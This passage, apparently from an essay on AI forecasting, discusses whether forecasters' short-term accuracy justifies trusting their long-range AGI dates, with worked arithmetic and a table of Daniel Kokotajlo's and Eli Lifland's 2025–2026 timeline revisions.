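The most relevant result for AGI dates is that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did only slightly worse than those who expected them later, and the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect AGI late because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress toward it. Such a person could predict next year's scores perfectly and still be wrong about AGI, or predict the scores badly and be right about AGI.

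Superforecasters did worse than AI experts in Todd's scorecard, which is a reason to discount superforecasters' predictions for 2027. It is weaker evidence against a 2047 date for AGI, which depends much more on what happens after today's trends end.

Good forecasters can also misjudge their own records. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, describes her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 as clearly too conservative by early March. Yet by November METR's highest figure for public models was 27 hours, close to her original median. METR had changed its tasks, but her verdict in March still looks premature. She also once decided that AI had disproved her prediction about publishing in a top mathematics journal, then checked and found the case more ambiguous.

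### Does accuracy over two years earn trust over twenty?

Suppose an eight-year-old is 128 centimetres tall and growing six centimetres a year. Extending the line predicts a height of 140 centimetres at age ten, which will probably be about right, and 248 centimetres at age 28. The good forecast for age ten is no evidence for the forecast for age 28, because the method leaves out what eventually stops the growth.

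Many successful AI forecasts also extend a trend. If the trend continues, a small error in the growth rate changes the forecast date only a little. Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to grow fourfold a year, and it grows fivefold. The forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.6 after two years and 87 after 20. But the level expected after 20 years will arrive after about 17, so the forecast date is only about three years too late. The greater risk is that the growth rate changes, and a two-year record contains little information about that.

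An older forecast shows how one wrong input can throw off the date even when the others are close. In 2020, Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive from the cost of computing, how much companies would spend, and how fast algorithms would improve. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later found that her estimates of cost and spending had been close. But she had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and he put the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at her rate and 243-fold at his.

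A good two-year record is therefore a reason to trust a forecaster's predictions for the next few years, particularly if it covers many predictions on different subjects. For a 20-year forecast, it is more useful to ask which assumptions the record has tested. For example, a correct prediction of the speedup at Anthropic is little extra reason to trust the same forecaster about the later step to superintelligence, which Tadepalli treats as a separate question.

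### One forecaster's dates, 2025–2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts show how much a date can move in 20 months. When *AI 2027* appeared, his median for the start of an intelligence explosion was 2028. The later rows use narrower milestones.

| When | Kokotajlo's forecast | Main evidence behind the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | A lower estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, and a new model |
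| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons, and strong coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Staff surveys of coding uplift, with revenue as a further check |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project reports that its timelines lengthened over 2025. Coding uplift was probably an important reason, since METR's first trial had found that AI tools slowed developers down, but the new model may explain part of the change.

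In April 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time of time horizons, with Kokotajlo's median falling from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, the second change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier. That change was a judgment about what the milestone requires, so a forecaster should record it separately from the measured change in the trend.

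Forecast revisions in 2026 also illustrate why shared indicators do little to settle a disagreement. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 at the start of the year to mid-2030 in April and January 2030 in August, according to Lifland and colleagues. Both forecasters moved their dates about two years earlier but remained roughly two years apart throughout.

METR's estimate in November narrowed the gap. Kokotajlo had previously given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and now he, Lifland and their co-authors all thought it likely in 2027. This was a large change for Lifland, whose August forecast implies roughly a 20% chance of an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, by the end of 2027. Going from 20% to more than 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4, and his starting probability for the superhuman researcher would have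 been lower, so the evidence would have to be stronger.

Some of the evidence was strong. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rise in the index of Anthropic's models as about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 afterward. But the 1.7x speedup that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI depends on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. A 50% share would reduce the speedup to 1.45x. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, now thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration, which would lower AI's share.

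Mowshowitz thinks the earlier dates are a step in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. There is a rough test for overreaction. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of p and updates consistently, the squares of all later changes should add up, on average, to no more than p × (1 − p). For a forecaster who starts at 40%, the limit is 0.24. If their forecast then moves to 20%, 50%, 30% and 70%, the squares add up to 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16, or 0.33. One such path could be bad luck, but a forecaster who regularly exceeds the limit is probably reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions with its updates, so it could run this test on its own forecasts.

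Until a milestone arrives or its date passes, forecasters can grade old dates only against their current opinion, which may change again. In 2025, Lifland set his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, although his model's output was December 2028. In August 2026 he was glad he had, because 2030 then looked more accurate. By November he thought an even stronger AI was likely in 2027, so the model's date looked better than his.
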